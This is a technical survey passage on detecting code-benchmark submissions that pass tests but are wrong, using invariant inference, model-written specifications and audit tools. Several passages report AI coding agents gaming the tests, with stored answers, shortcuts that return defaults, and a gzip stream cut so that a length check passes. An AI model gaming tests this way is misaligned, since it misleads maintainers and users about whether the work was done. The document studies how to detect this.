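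Later work has adapted the idea. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and generated tests to discard bad tests when no reference solution is available. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs by symbolic equivalence and compares its method with CodeT. On the longer problems in one benchmark, it limited CodeT to 100 generated tests per problem instead of 500, because generating tests for those problems took much more computation.

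Selecting by agreement has also worked on repository patches. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, pooled patches from six systems for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PatchFusion, looks for edits that recur in the text of the patches and runs no tests while choosing. Its final patches passed the benchmark's tests on 426 tasks, compared with 396 for the best single system. The pool contained at least one passing patch for 443 tasks. But overfitted patches also pass these tests, so the score doesn't show whether agreement favours patches that meet the specification.

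In one task from the Django web framework, all six patches failed. Some fixed only the code that prepares a set of environment variables, and others only the code that passes them to another program. PatchFusion combined the two edits into a patch that passed. Comparing the behaviour of the six patches could not have identified a correct one.

Agreement on invariants is weaker evidence per run than agreement on outputs, because many outputs can satisfy the same invariant. Wrong programs that return different answers can also outvote correct ones on an invariant. Suppose four submissions return the correct answer, 12, and five others return −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. The correct submissions are the largest group with the same output, but the five wrong ones form a majority that satisfies "the result is negative".

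Invariants have the advantage that they can tolerate legitimate differences between submissions, as in the shortest-route example. For coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 5 and an amount of 6, one submission might return 5 and 1 and another 4 and 2, and both satisfy the property that the coins add up to the amount. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems because they allowed several valid outputs, which made correctness hard to assess. Consensus invariants might be worth the extra effort for those problems.

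### When to believe a lone dissenter

A submission that disagrees with all the others is probably faulty if it violates a plain requirement of the task on many ordinary inputs. For example, the program with the stored coin answers returns an empty list for almost any new amount. Agreement among the other submissions is more convincing if they come from several models.

The majority deserves less trust if the submissions disagree only on edge cases or over a requirement that is easy to overlook. In the coin task, an obvious approach is to keep taking the largest coin that fits. This greedy method always works for coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, so it passes every test. But for coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it returns three coins (4, 1 and 1) instead of two (3 and 3).

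Suppose eight of the nine submissions are greedy and the ninth is correct. All nine return coins with the right sum, so checking the sum doesn't distinguish them. If the inputs list the coins in ascending order and every amount is at least as large as the largest coin, the eight greedy programs also satisfy "the last coin value appears in the returned list". The correct program violates this property when it returns 3 and 3, so the tester flags the only correct submission.

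The input that caused the flag is more useful here than the vote. A person can see that 3 and 3 make 6 with two coins instead of three, so the other eight submissions are wrong. Checking is harder when the task statement is ambiguous or the right answer takes a long calculation, but a tester should still try to settle the disputed input from the specification before rejecting any submission. If all nine submissions are greedy, they may return the same coins on every input, and the tester has no disagreement to investigate.

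## Invariants proposed by a language model

When every submission for the coin task is greedy, comparing them doesn't reveal their shared error. They break the requirement that no shorter list of coins adds up to the amount, and Daikon has no template for that requirement. But a language model that has read the task could write a small function that tries every shorter list, and the tester could run it on each result.

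With some variation, several recent tools have a language model write candidate properties as ordinary code, then check which ones hold when the program runs. The properties no longer have to fit a template, but they can be wrong in new ways. Their code can also change the program's data or never finish running.

### How Oca proposes and checks candidates

Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, describe Oca, an invariant detector for Java. (Ernst also created Daikon, and both tools bear the name of a root vegetable.)

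One of their examples comes from Spring, a widely used Java framework. A method called convert receives a collection and a target type. If the collection's type is already acceptable, the method returns the collection unchanged. Oca reports this rule at the method's exit:

`!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source`

In words, either the source type is not assignable to the target type, or the result is the source itself. For the same method, Daikon reports only that one field, conversionService, is unchanged, which is true but gives no information about what the method does. The useful property depends on a call to isAssignableTo, one of Spring's own methods, and Daikon's templates contain no such calls.

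Oca sends the model one prompt for each method entry and exit, requesting up to five true-or-false expressions. The prompt always includes the method's source code and the variables in scope. It also includes the surrounding class's documentation, fields and method signatures, and one or two worked examples. Arvan and colleagues chose this combination by counting how many candidates held on six large Java projects. Adding worked examples to the basic prompt raised the total from 17,643 to 19,273, and adding the class information raised it to 20,518. They point out that a trivial property adds as much to this count as a meaningful one. However, in ten methods they inspected, the class information usually led to more meaningful candidates, and no other version of the prompt produced the rule for convert.

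Some candidates are useless or malformed, so Oca filters them before running anything. It rejects obvious tautologies, expressions that mention unavailable variables, and code that might cause trouble, such as object creation. It then inserts the remaining candidates into the source code and compiles the project. If the compiler reports an error inside a candidate, Oca removes that candidate and recompiles.

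The filter also excludes lambdas and streams, which Java programmers normally use to check every element of a list in a single expression. Oca may therefore miss some properties that Daikon's templates cover, such as a list being sorted, unless the project has a method that tests for them. Oca appears to have no equivalent of orig(x), Daikon's notation for the value of x at method entry, so it could not easily express that a call increases a counter by 1.

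Each candidate is wrapped in a probe and inserted either at the start of the method or just before each return. The project's test suite then runs as usual. Oca reports a candidate if at least one run evaluates it and no evaluation returns false or throws an exception. A reported candidate is a likely invariant in the same sense as Daikon's. Daikon checks its candidates after the run, against a recorded trace. Oca checks them while the program is running, because an arbitrary expression might need any part of the program's state.

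Checking in place can disturb the program. A candidate might call a method that removes an item from a list, which would make every later result suspect. Proving that a call has no such side effect is often impractical, so Oca relies on the tests to reveal one. If a test that used to pass now fails, Oca reruns it with different subsets of candidates to isolate those responsible, a technique called delta debugging. It then disables them and runs the suite again. Oca misses a side effect that doesn't change any test's result, so a benchmark with only a few tests per task would offer little protection.

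A candidate can also call a method that contains probes. For example, a candidate for convert might call the conversion service again. That call may pass other converters values that the program itself would never have passed them, and so unfairly falsify their invariants. Two candidates could also trigger each other forever. Oca prevents both problems by allowing only one check at a time on each thread.

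A single candidate can still hang, for example by calling a method that waits indefinitely. Oca stops a run that produces no output for too long or exceeds its time limit. It then disables the candidate it was evaluating and starts again with twice the time.

### How many of the invariants are spurious

To compare the two tools' output, Arvan and colleagues sampled 50 invariants from each, covering 19 methods in the six projects. One author rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions to disguise their origin. Two others then judged whether each property followed from the code and the programmers' evident intent, or merely held in the available tests. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third author settled the rest.

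Of Daikon's 50 invariants, 38 (76%) were spurious, compared with 9 (18%) of Oca's. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A model that reads names and comments can avoid proposing that a year is always greater than a month, while Daikon discards that invariant only when an input contradicts it.

Even an 18% error rate is high for a check that flags a submission for violating any invariant. If a tester used ten invariants with that error rate, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were sound would be 14%. A spurious invariant does harm only when a correct submission violates it, but this happens in situations that the tests missed, which fresh inputs are meant to explore.

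Oca's invariants are also more varied. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of them called one of the project's own methods and 5% related more than three variables, neither of which Daikon's templates allow.

### Twenty-five bugs with the revealing input supplied

The experiment closest to checking a benchmark submission used real bugs from Defects4J. Arvan and colleagues took the latest five bugs from each of five projects and followed the same procedure for both tools:

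1. Infer invariants from the buggy version's test suite, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug.
2. Run the bug-revealing tests and note which invariants they falsify.
3. Discard any of those invariants that the fixed version also falsifies somewhere in its full test suite.

A tool exposed a bug if at least one invariant remained.

| Project | Bugs | Exposed by Daikon | Exposed by Oca |
|---|---|---|---|
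| Cli | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Codec | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Collections | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gson | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Math | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 4 (16%) | 9 (36%) |

Most of Oca's lead comes from Collections. On the other 20 bugs, Oca exposed four and Daikon exposed three. The five projects are also an unusual selection, because Arvan and colleagues had to exclude projects on which Daikon crashed or exceeded the 72-hour time limit.

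Both tools succeeded on the bug Math-105. The buggy method returns the sum of squared errors of a statistical model, which can't be negative, and both tools inferred "result ≥ 0" from the ordinary tests. On the revealing input, rounding errors made the method return about −0.000000000000007, which violated the invariant. The tools inferred this correct invariant from a faulty program because the fault was rare enough that ordinary runs still behaved correctly.

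These rates leave out the hardest part of detection, which is finding an input that reveals the bug, because the experiment supplied that input. Defects4J has such inputs only because developers had already found the bugs. A benchmark tester has to find the inputs, and an invariant can't be violated on an input that nobody tries. In the calendar task, a test of four random dates would expose the leap-year error about once in 400 attempts. If the wrong answer then violated an invariant 36% of the time, the overall chance of detection would be about one in 1,100.

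The third step gives the tools further help by using the fixed version to remove spurious invariants that the revealing tests also falsified. The experiment therefore does not measure a false-alarm rate, and a tester without a reference solution would have to work out which of the falsified invariants mattered.

### Time and disk space

Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 GB of disk space to process the 11 projects, while Oca took 566 minutes and 27 GB. Oca also used about 107 million tokens, which cost about $55. Its model, gpt-4.1-mini, is small and now old.

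Daikon's totals exclude its worst failures. For Netty, a networking library, recording the full trace took almost 60 hours and filled 2.3 TB, and Daikon then failed after another 10.5 hours. For libGDX, a game framework, the trace had reached 1.9 TB when recording hit the 72-hour limit. Arvan and colleagues reran these two projects and a third with a setting that records only a sample of the later calls to each method. Even so, Netty accounted for more than half of Daikon's total time. Daikon was faster than Oca on four of the 11 projects, so its main disadvantage is that a single large project can take up most of its time or make it fail.

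That is a serious disadvantage for a benchmark built from whole repositories. Oca averages 51 minutes and $5 per project, so checking one submission for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take about 18 days on one machine and cost roughly $2,500. At Daikon's average, the same check would take about 89 days and produce 38 TB of files, even if no runs failed. Restricting the check to the methods near a patch would reduce these figures. Oca handles only Java, but its design requires little more than source code and a test suite, so a Python version seems feasible.

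### Candidates from the code and from the task text

Oca's prompt always contains the code being examined, which is a problem if that code is wrong. Given the calendar submission with the leap-year error, a model might propose that February has 29 days exactly when the year is divisible by four. No run of that submission can falsify this property. A run of a correct solution could falsify it, but the tester may not have a correct solution.

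If the model is instead given only the task text, which includes the words "Gregorian calendar", it may write the correct rule. Oca discards a candidate as soon as a run violates it, on the assumption that the candidate is wrong. When a candidate comes from the task text, the program may be wrong instead, and discarding the candidate would discard the evidence of that, so someone has to decide which of the two is at fault.

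In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) used 525 Defects4J bugs to test postconditions written by GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model. A postcondition is a property that must hold when a method finishes. One prompt contained the method's comments and the surrounding class, and the other also contained the buggy code. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test on the fixed version and failed in at least one test on the buggy version.

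Together, the two models and two prompts caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12%). One of these bugs was in a Java library for command-line programs, where a method that was supposed to wrap text at a given width sometimes produced longer lines. The comment described the width as the number of characters per line, and from this GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeds that width.

GPT-4's postconditions caught 47 bugs when the prompt included the buggy method and 35 when it didn't, contrary to the worry about faulty code. Endres and colleagues suggest that the comments were often incomplete and that, without the code, GPT-4 wrote more postconditions that failed to compile. But their scoring cannot show how often a postcondition required the faulty behaviour, because such a postcondition would fail on the fixed version and not be counted. Like Oca's experiment, this one relied on tests known to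 reveal the bugs.

They also ran Daikon on 101 bugs that either their method or another tool had caught. It produced a property that separated the buggy version from the fixed one in only three cases, and two of those properties were spurious. For Math-95, Daikon inferred that the result was always close to 1.0 or 1.5, although the correct method can return many other values. The selection favoured the other methods, since it included only bugs that at least one of them had caught.

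A second experiment measured how well postconditions written from a text description can rule out faulty programs. GPT-4 wrote postconditions for 164 short Python tasks without seeing a solution. Endres and colleagues then ran the correct postconditions on faulty programs from GPT-3.5, which had made some of the mistakes naturally and others on request.

| What the prompt requested | Correct postconditions | Faulty programs rejected | Natural mistakes only |
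|---|---|---|---|
| The method's full behaviour | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| One aspect of its behaviour | 77% | 52% | 40% |

Simpler properties are more often correct, but they accept more faulty programs. Natural mistakes were harder to catch than deliberate ones, and a benchmark's submissions mostly contain natural mistakes. Checks on the result's type were the most common kind of property and rejected only 14% of the natural mistakes, while equations that tied the result to other values rejected 82%.

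### Checking a patch against its description

Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026) built PatchGuru, a more recent tool that finds its own inputs, to check pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project. A model reads the request's description, the discussion, any linked issues and some surrounding code. It then writes a small program that contains the old and new versions of the changed function, a set of inputs, and assertions about how the two versions should compare. For example, if a patch should make a function return one more than before, the assertion is that the new result equals the old result plus 1.

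If all the assertions hold, the model broadens them and tries more unusual inputs. It receives the code changes only after an assertion fails, when it reviews the failure and decides whether the patch or the assertion is wrong.

One patch was supposed to make the URL checker in Marshmallow, a Python library for validating data, accept file addresses without a host name. It passed the first assertion, which used an address beginning with "file://". The model then tried "FILE://", which the patch wrongly rejected. The old version had rejected it too, so a search for unexpected changes in behaviour would have missed the error.

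Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru with GPT-5-mini on 400 merged pull requests from four Python projects. All 400 had already passed the projects' normal review. PatchGuru produced working checks for 336 and raised 39 warnings, of which 24 were true inconsistencies between the patch and its description. Twelve of those 24 were previously unknown bugs, and the developers confirmed all twelve. On average, each pull request cost $0.07 and took 8.9 minutes.

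In seven of the 24 cases, the code behaved sensibly and the description was inaccurate, so only 17 of the 39 warnings pointed to faulty code. Of the 15 false alarms, eight came from unrealistic inputs, such as values the rest of the program would never pass to the function, and three came from incorrect assertions. The experiment doesn't show how many faulty patches PatchGuru missed, and it covered only requests that changed a single function.

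PatchGuru's setting resembles that of SWE-bench. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified itself. Each model read an issue and the relevant code, then wrote conditions to check before and after the affected functions ran. The conditions had to hold for the fixed repository in every test and fail for the buggy one in the tests that reveal the issue. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 20.2% of the 500 issues, although its patches resolved 45.8%.

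Much of the difficulty was technical. A third of Claude's classified failures came from missing imports or undefined names, and another 12% from checks that never ran. When Chen and colleagues supplied the surrounding code for 198 of the issues, four models succeeded on 53% to 63% of them. Newer models would probably do better, since these all date from 2025.

A task's text can also mislead a model. A bug report describes both the faulty and the desired behaviour, and a model can confuse the two. In one failure, a Django issue asked for a certain kind of set to support Python's reversed function, but the model Qwen3-32B wrote a condition that required the call to fail with an error, as it did before the fix. The condition therefore rejected the corrected code.

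Conditions inside a program are harder to write than conditions on its result, because they depend on the algorithm. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked Qwen2.5-Coder models to insert assertions into correct solutions to contest problems. The best model's assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs and rejected only about 26% of the faulty variants that reached them. Special training raised these figures to 0.81 and 68%.

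### Using a model to find counterexamples

A model can also test candidate invariants by writing inputs that might falsify them. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra and colleagues (2026) tested this on assertions from SpecFuzzer, another tool that infers properties from runs. The new inputs eliminated up to 11.68% of the invalid assertions, leaving at least 88% in place, and raised precision by up to 7% without removing valid assertions.

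*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) had more success with nine standard data structures in C++. GPT-4o wrote properties that should hold before and after every public operation, and sequences of operations to test them. The sequences exercised the program without specifying expected results, and any property that failed was revised or discarded. This filter raised the share of properties that passed a separate set of unit tests from 77% to 100%, and a manual review found the filtered properties correct. The properties also caught 118 of the 1,057 deliberately altered programs that the unit tests had missed.

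A comparison with Daikon showed that the unit tests alone would have been a weak guarantee of correctness. Seven of Daikon's properties passed the tests but were wrong. One was that the elements of a list are always in ascending order. This held in both sets of tests because they happened to add elements in that order.

Sun and colleagues had corrected the bugs in these programs before the experiment. On a faulty submission, the same filter could discard a correct property. If a model correctly proposed that February 1900 has 28 days and then tested the year 1900, the submission with the leap-year error would return 29, and the filter would reject the property. Counterexamples are therefore safest when they run on a trusted reference solution. Without one, a tester should keep each falsified property with the input that falsified it, and compare both with the task.

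### When one model writes both the solution and the check

A model that misinterprets a task when writing a solution may make the same mistake when writing the check. If both leave out the century rule for leap years, the faulty program passes the check on every date. The risk is greatest when the check is a copy of the solution. Endres and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to write such copies when asked to describe a method's full behaviour.

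A proof that the program satisfies the check doesn't remove this risk. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. For one program, the verifier accepted both a correct postcondition and incorrect ones from other attempts. Separate test assertions exposed the errors.

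A model asked to check specifications can also miss faults. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports seven faulty specifications that a model acting as judge had approved. Random testing caught two of them.

However, a model's solutions and checks often fail in different ways. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 91.3% of the function-level tasks in CodeSpecBench but wrote fully adequate conditions for only 41.8%. In one task, a model had to replace every period in an internet address with "[.]". Its solution was correct, but its check required the result to contain no periods, so the check rejected every correct answer. With models like these, a tester would more often find a bad check on a good program than a mistake shared by both. Such checks can still be useful in bulk. When Chen and colleagues used generated conditions to choose among several solutions from Qwen3-32B,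 the share of correct first choices rose from 71.2% to 73.9%.

Having a different model write the check should help, since programs from different models share fewer failures. But what information that model receives may matter more. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for small Python functions whose short descriptions left out rules about unusual inputs. The model never saw the functions' code, because a tester that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. Its tests caught 27 of 30 faulty functions when it received the full rules as a paragraph, but only two when it planned the tests from the short description alone.

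The full rules, given as a checklist, improved the final code by 38 percentage points over a baseline that was only told to test unusual inputs. The gain was the same whether the functions came from Sonnet itself or from two other Claude models, so the tests were not noticeably worse when the same model wrote the solution. But Haeri and Ghelichi gave the test writer rules that the solution's author had never seen, whereas in most benchmarks both would read the same task text. If that text leaves out a rule, the result of two in 30 is more realistic, even when a different model writes the check.

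## How invariants compare with other checks on passing solutions

Benchmark maintainers who distrust their tests can already re-examine passing submissions by holding some tests back, having a model read the code, writing more tests, or comparing each submission with the reference solution. Inferred invariants are worth the extra work only if they catch incorrect submissions that these checks miss or reduce the effort these checks take.

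### Held-out tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* tests three commercial coding agents, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 154 hard programming-contest problems. In nine of these problems, the grader rejects some valid answers or contains a faulty test.

On the 145 sound problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Two contained stored answers, three used a shortcut that didn't work in general, and four were honest attempts. *EvilGenie* counts the honest attempts as false positives because it studies cheating. A benchmark maintainer would still want to know about them, since three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

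Three other shortcuts, all from the Claude agent, passed the held-out tests too. Those tests were a random sample of each problem's original tests, so any kind of input missing from the originals was also missing from the sample. An invariant check avoids this weakness if the tester draws fresh inputs from the whole permitted range. But a tester with such inputs and a reference solution can usually compare the submitted solution's outputs with the reference's directly.

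The researchers also had seven models judge, from the problem statement and the submitted code, whether each solution cheated. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 made one. But the 308 submissions in this trial included only 12 cases of cheating. People also reviewed few of the submissions that no check had flagged, so a case that every check missed might never have been found. A judge that looks for cheating should clear an honest mistake, such as the leap-year error, even though the program is still wrong.

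Judges do much worse on longer and subtler material. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on 517 synthetic records of an agent and a user working on software together, 268 of which contain some form of cheating. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it could compare ten. Both scores are macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the cheating records and how well it identifies the harmless ones. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on the full set. Claude Opus 4.5 scored poorly on single records because it flagged so few, although every record it flagged contained cheating.

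Some judges cleared a record because the user in it had accepted the work, or because the agent had openly admitted taking a shortcut. An invariant check can't make this mistake because it uses only recorded values. However, invariants would rarely help with the categories the judges struggled with most, such as style manipulation, information leakage and tool abuse, because these often leave a function's results unchanged.

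### Adding tests after the benchmark is published

The easiest extra check is to run tests that the project already has. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran all the others on 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

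Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write new tests and ran each one on both the reference solution and the passing submissions. When a submission behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong.

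Yu and colleagues report a larger headline figure of 345 wrongly passed patches across SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The new tests account for 262 of them. The researchers found the other 83 when they fixed the script that reads test results from the log, because it had been misreading some test names. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task, not counting the time spent reviewing them.

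PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues' tool, searches for differences more directly. It gives a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the submission and the reference solution, and has it write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. To exclude unreliable tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

A difference from the reference solution is often hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right. They could not decide about the other 51, so the share of wrong patches among the 77 could be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

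One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create ordinary points because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which allowed ordinary points but also points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate.

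One of the undecided patches addressed a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that prevented certain figures from being saved to a file. After the submission's repair, a reloaded figure no longer has its canvas, the object it is drawn on, whereas the canvas remains available after the developers' repair. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right, and the submission's approach is common practice.

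A comparison of invariants would raise the same difficulty, without giving the reviewer a test to run.

Direct comparison is also harder in Python than the Java experiments suggest. RGT relied on general-purpose test generators. Wang and colleagues tried two such generators for Python, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. Neither revealed any differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56 of the patches. Pynguin produced tests for only three patches, mostly because it crashed, and CoverUp produced tests for 40.

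### Audits that start from the task text

TestJack, the auditing tool of Yao and colleagues, tries to establish whether a difference breaks a requirement. It treats the behaviour that the tests check as part of the behaviour that the task requires, which is in turn part of what the reference solution does:

tested ⊆ required ⊆ reference

The calendar task requires correct results for every permitted input, but its tests check only four. The reference solution meets this requirement and also has behavior that the task does not specify, such as returning a particular error message for month 13.

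A passing submission can therefore be wrong only about behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't check. To prove such a fault, TestJack looks for what Yao and colleagues call a witness test, which has to meet three conditions:

1. It checks something that the task requires.
2. The reference solution passes it.
3. The submission fails it.

A submission can falsify an invariant inferred from the reference solution for different reasons. It may break a requirement, such as that the result is at least 28. It may make a different choice about something like the length of the error message for month 13. Or the invariant may be spurious, like month < year, which isn't true of the reference solution in general. A tester can rule out this last possibility by running the reference solution on the same input. But someone has to read the task to tell whether it requires the property, because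 running the programs can't show that.

TestJack uses one model to audit the submission and another to check the audit. The first breaks the task text into separate requirements, looks for parts of the submission that the official tests never run, and writes tests for the faults it suspects. The second discards any test that checks for something the task doesn't require. It relies on the task text and ignores the reference solution, so that incidental choices in that solution don't become requirements.

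Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing submissions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

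The 34.4% used earlier to estimate INVALIDATOR's precision comes from the total, which mostly reflects DeepSWE, a set of long tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. Without DeepSWE, the share falls to 18.6%. For SWE-bench Verified, the right figure is 7.6%, which would lower INVALIDATOR's estimated precision to about 39%.

Some of the refutations are also debatable. TestJack has a reduced version that audits a few submissions for each task and replays the resulting tests on the rest. Yao and colleagues tried both versions on three benchmarks, where the full audit refuted 1,265 submissions and the reduced version 1,863. The full audit agreed with only 49% of the reduced version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to tasks whose text leaves a requirement unclear. By their count, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have this problem.

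TestJack's rule for unclear requirements resembles a vote. If the task text states a requirement, any submission that breaks it is wrong. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack counts how many models usually ignored it. When more than half did, it treats the task text as faulty and doesn't mark the submissions wrong. This avoids penalising models for reading an unclear text differently from its author, but it could also excuse a mistake that most models share. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may misread a task in the same way, or recognise an implied requirement and skip it because no test rewards it.

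In one DeepSWE task, for example, a text display needs a flag that shows whether it is following the newest entries. The task doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 submissions that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true for an empty display, while the reference solution sets it to false. All 30 submissions would therefore violate invariants inferred from the reference solution, and the reference solution would violate consensus invariants. Neither result would be informative, because both readings fit the task description.

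The assumption that the three kinds of behaviour are nested can also fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of one of the benchmarks in the table, lists tasks whose instructions contradict their tests, and others whose tests require behaviour that is not in the instructions. If the reference solution lacks something the task requires, TestJack discards every test that could reveal the same gap in a submission. Invariants inferred from that reference solution would also miss the gap.

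### What a detector would record for known faulty submissions

The cases below are based on documented submissions, not an experiment. They describe what a detector would probably record if a tester ran it on each submission.

One DeepSWE task includes a test that requires one compressed stream to be shorter than another. When a submission's stream was too long, its code cut the stream to one byte shorter than the other. The result passed, but it was no longer a valid gzip file (gzip is a common compression format).

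The most obvious invariant, that the first stream is shorter than the second, holds for this submission as well as for the reference solution. If every recorded run triggered the cut, Daikon could also report that the lengths always differed by exactly one byte. That property probably would not hold for the reference solution, so it is useful to check the submission's own invariants against the reference solution's trace. But Daikon would not report the property if the data happened to compress well in even one of the submission's runs.

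A tester could instead add a variable that records whether each stream decompresses to the original data. The fault would then show up the first time the code cut a stream, probably during the official test. Daikon would not create that variable on its own, and a tester who thought of it could write a test for the same property directly.

**An array assigned to itself.** Another DeepSWE task extends a scripting language with assignments such as a[::-1] = b, which copies the elements of b into a in reverse order. One submission copied the elements one by one, straight into the target array. This works if a and b are separate arrays, as they were in all the official tests. But if a is [1, 2, 3] and a program runs a[::-1] = a, the submission writes 1 into the last position, leaves 2 in the middle, and then copies the last position into the first. The 3 has already been overwritten, so the result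 is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1].

A detector would probably infer from the official tests that an assignment never changes the array on its right-hand side. Both the faulty submission and a correct solution violate this property when they run `a[::-1] = a`, because the same array is on both sides. A better property is that after `a[::-1] = b`, the new contents of `a` are the reverse of the old contents of `b`. Daikon has a template for reversed arrays, and the faulty result `[1, 2, 1]` would violate it. However, Daikon would report the property only if the tester separated full reversals from other slices, and the tester would still have to try assigning an array to itself.

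Daikon could prompt the tester to do so by reporting that the two arrays were never the same object in the tests. However, the language's interpreter is written in Go, and Daikon has no front end for Go.

Readers can attach notes to books in Open Library, an online book catalogue. One SWE-bench Pro task requires a function that moves these notes from one record to another. If some conflict with notes already there, the function should keep the conflicting notes and report how many it could not move. The official test contains exactly one conflict, and one submission returned 1 whenever there was any conflict.

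Suppose the tester records the number of conflicts as an extra variable. Runs of the reference solution then yield the invariant that the reported count equals this number. The submission satisfies the invariant on the official test but violates it on any new input with two conflicts. Unlike the square-root table that returned 0, this stored answer violates a very simple property on ordinary inputs.

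Still, the violation doesn't prove the submission wrong, because the task text describes a conflict as "one failure", and a reader could treat the whole operation as a single failure. Yao and colleagues rely more on a second fault, that the submission also abandons notes that could have moved without conflict. A detector could expose this fault through the number of notes moved, if the tester includes notes with and without conflicts in the same run.

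One shortcut in *EvilGenie* solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a default answer of 0 for all large ones. If Daikon analysed the large inputs separately, it would report "result = 0". But 0 is also the right answer for most large inputs. If one in 500 had a different answer, 100 random large inputs would have an 82% chance of including none of them, and Daikon would then report "result = 0" for a correct solution too.

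Invariants work best on faults in a program's data. One DeepSWE task adds a new cookie container to httpx, a Python library for web requests. Some cookies carry a mark that restricts them to encrypted connections, and one submission dropped this mark when it copied cookies from an older container. The official tests copied only unmarked cookies and checked marked ones only when they came directly from a website.

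If the tester copies a marked cookie and records its fields before and after, the values match in the reference solution but not in the faulty one. The broken invariant is an equality, one of the simplest templates, and it exposes the mistake at the copying step. A test of external behavior would have to copy the cookie and then check whether the program sends it over an unencrypted connection. Catching the fault with the invariant still requires an input that the official tests lacked.

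### Effects outside the recorded variables

A detector can't find a fault in something it doesn't record. One SWE-bench Pro task asked for a list of image files for each album in Navidrome, a music server. One submission added the list to the program's album data but never added the database column to store it. The only graded test checks that the server finds an image called cover.jpg, which it can do without a database, so every variable recorded during the test would look right.

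Yao and colleagues found that the graded test ran only 6.7% of the lines the submission added. The project's storage tests fail on this submission because the column is missing, but the benchmark doesn't run them. Running all the existing tests, the check that takes the least effort, would catch this error, but an invariant check on the graded test would not.

Files, network messages and running time cause similar problems. A detector that waited for the three slow submissions in *EvilGenie* to finish would have classed them as correct. A tester can record the elapsed time or the contents of a file as another variable, but has to suspect the problem first. Code that behaves differently when it detects a test may also behave well while a detector is recording it.

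### Choosing submissions to inspect

Since a violated invariant doesn't prove a fault, it may be more useful for deciding which submissions to audit carefully. Careful audits are fairly expensive. The cheaper version of TestJack cost $4,037 on three benchmarks, which Yao and colleagues put at 15.4% of the cost of auditing every submission, so the full audit cost about $9 per submission.

The cheaper version picks the submissions to audit at random. Yao and colleagues note that this wastes effort on sound submissions, and invariants might allow a better choice. INVALIDATOR's invariant rules caught 51% of overfitted patches and flagged 7% of correct ones. If those rates applied to the 805 passing submissions from SWE-bench Verified, this is how three ways of spending the audit budget would compare:

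| Submissions audited | Number of audits | Faulty ones among them | Cost at $9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed | 805 | 61 | about $7,200 |
| Those that the invariant rules flag | 81 | 31 | about $730 |
| The same number, picked at random | 81 | 6 | about $730 |

The middle row is probably optimistic, because its error rates come from Java patches generated by older repair tools and it doesn't count the resources needed to run the detector. The gain would be smaller on DeepSWE, where a random pick is already faulty 43.5% of the time.

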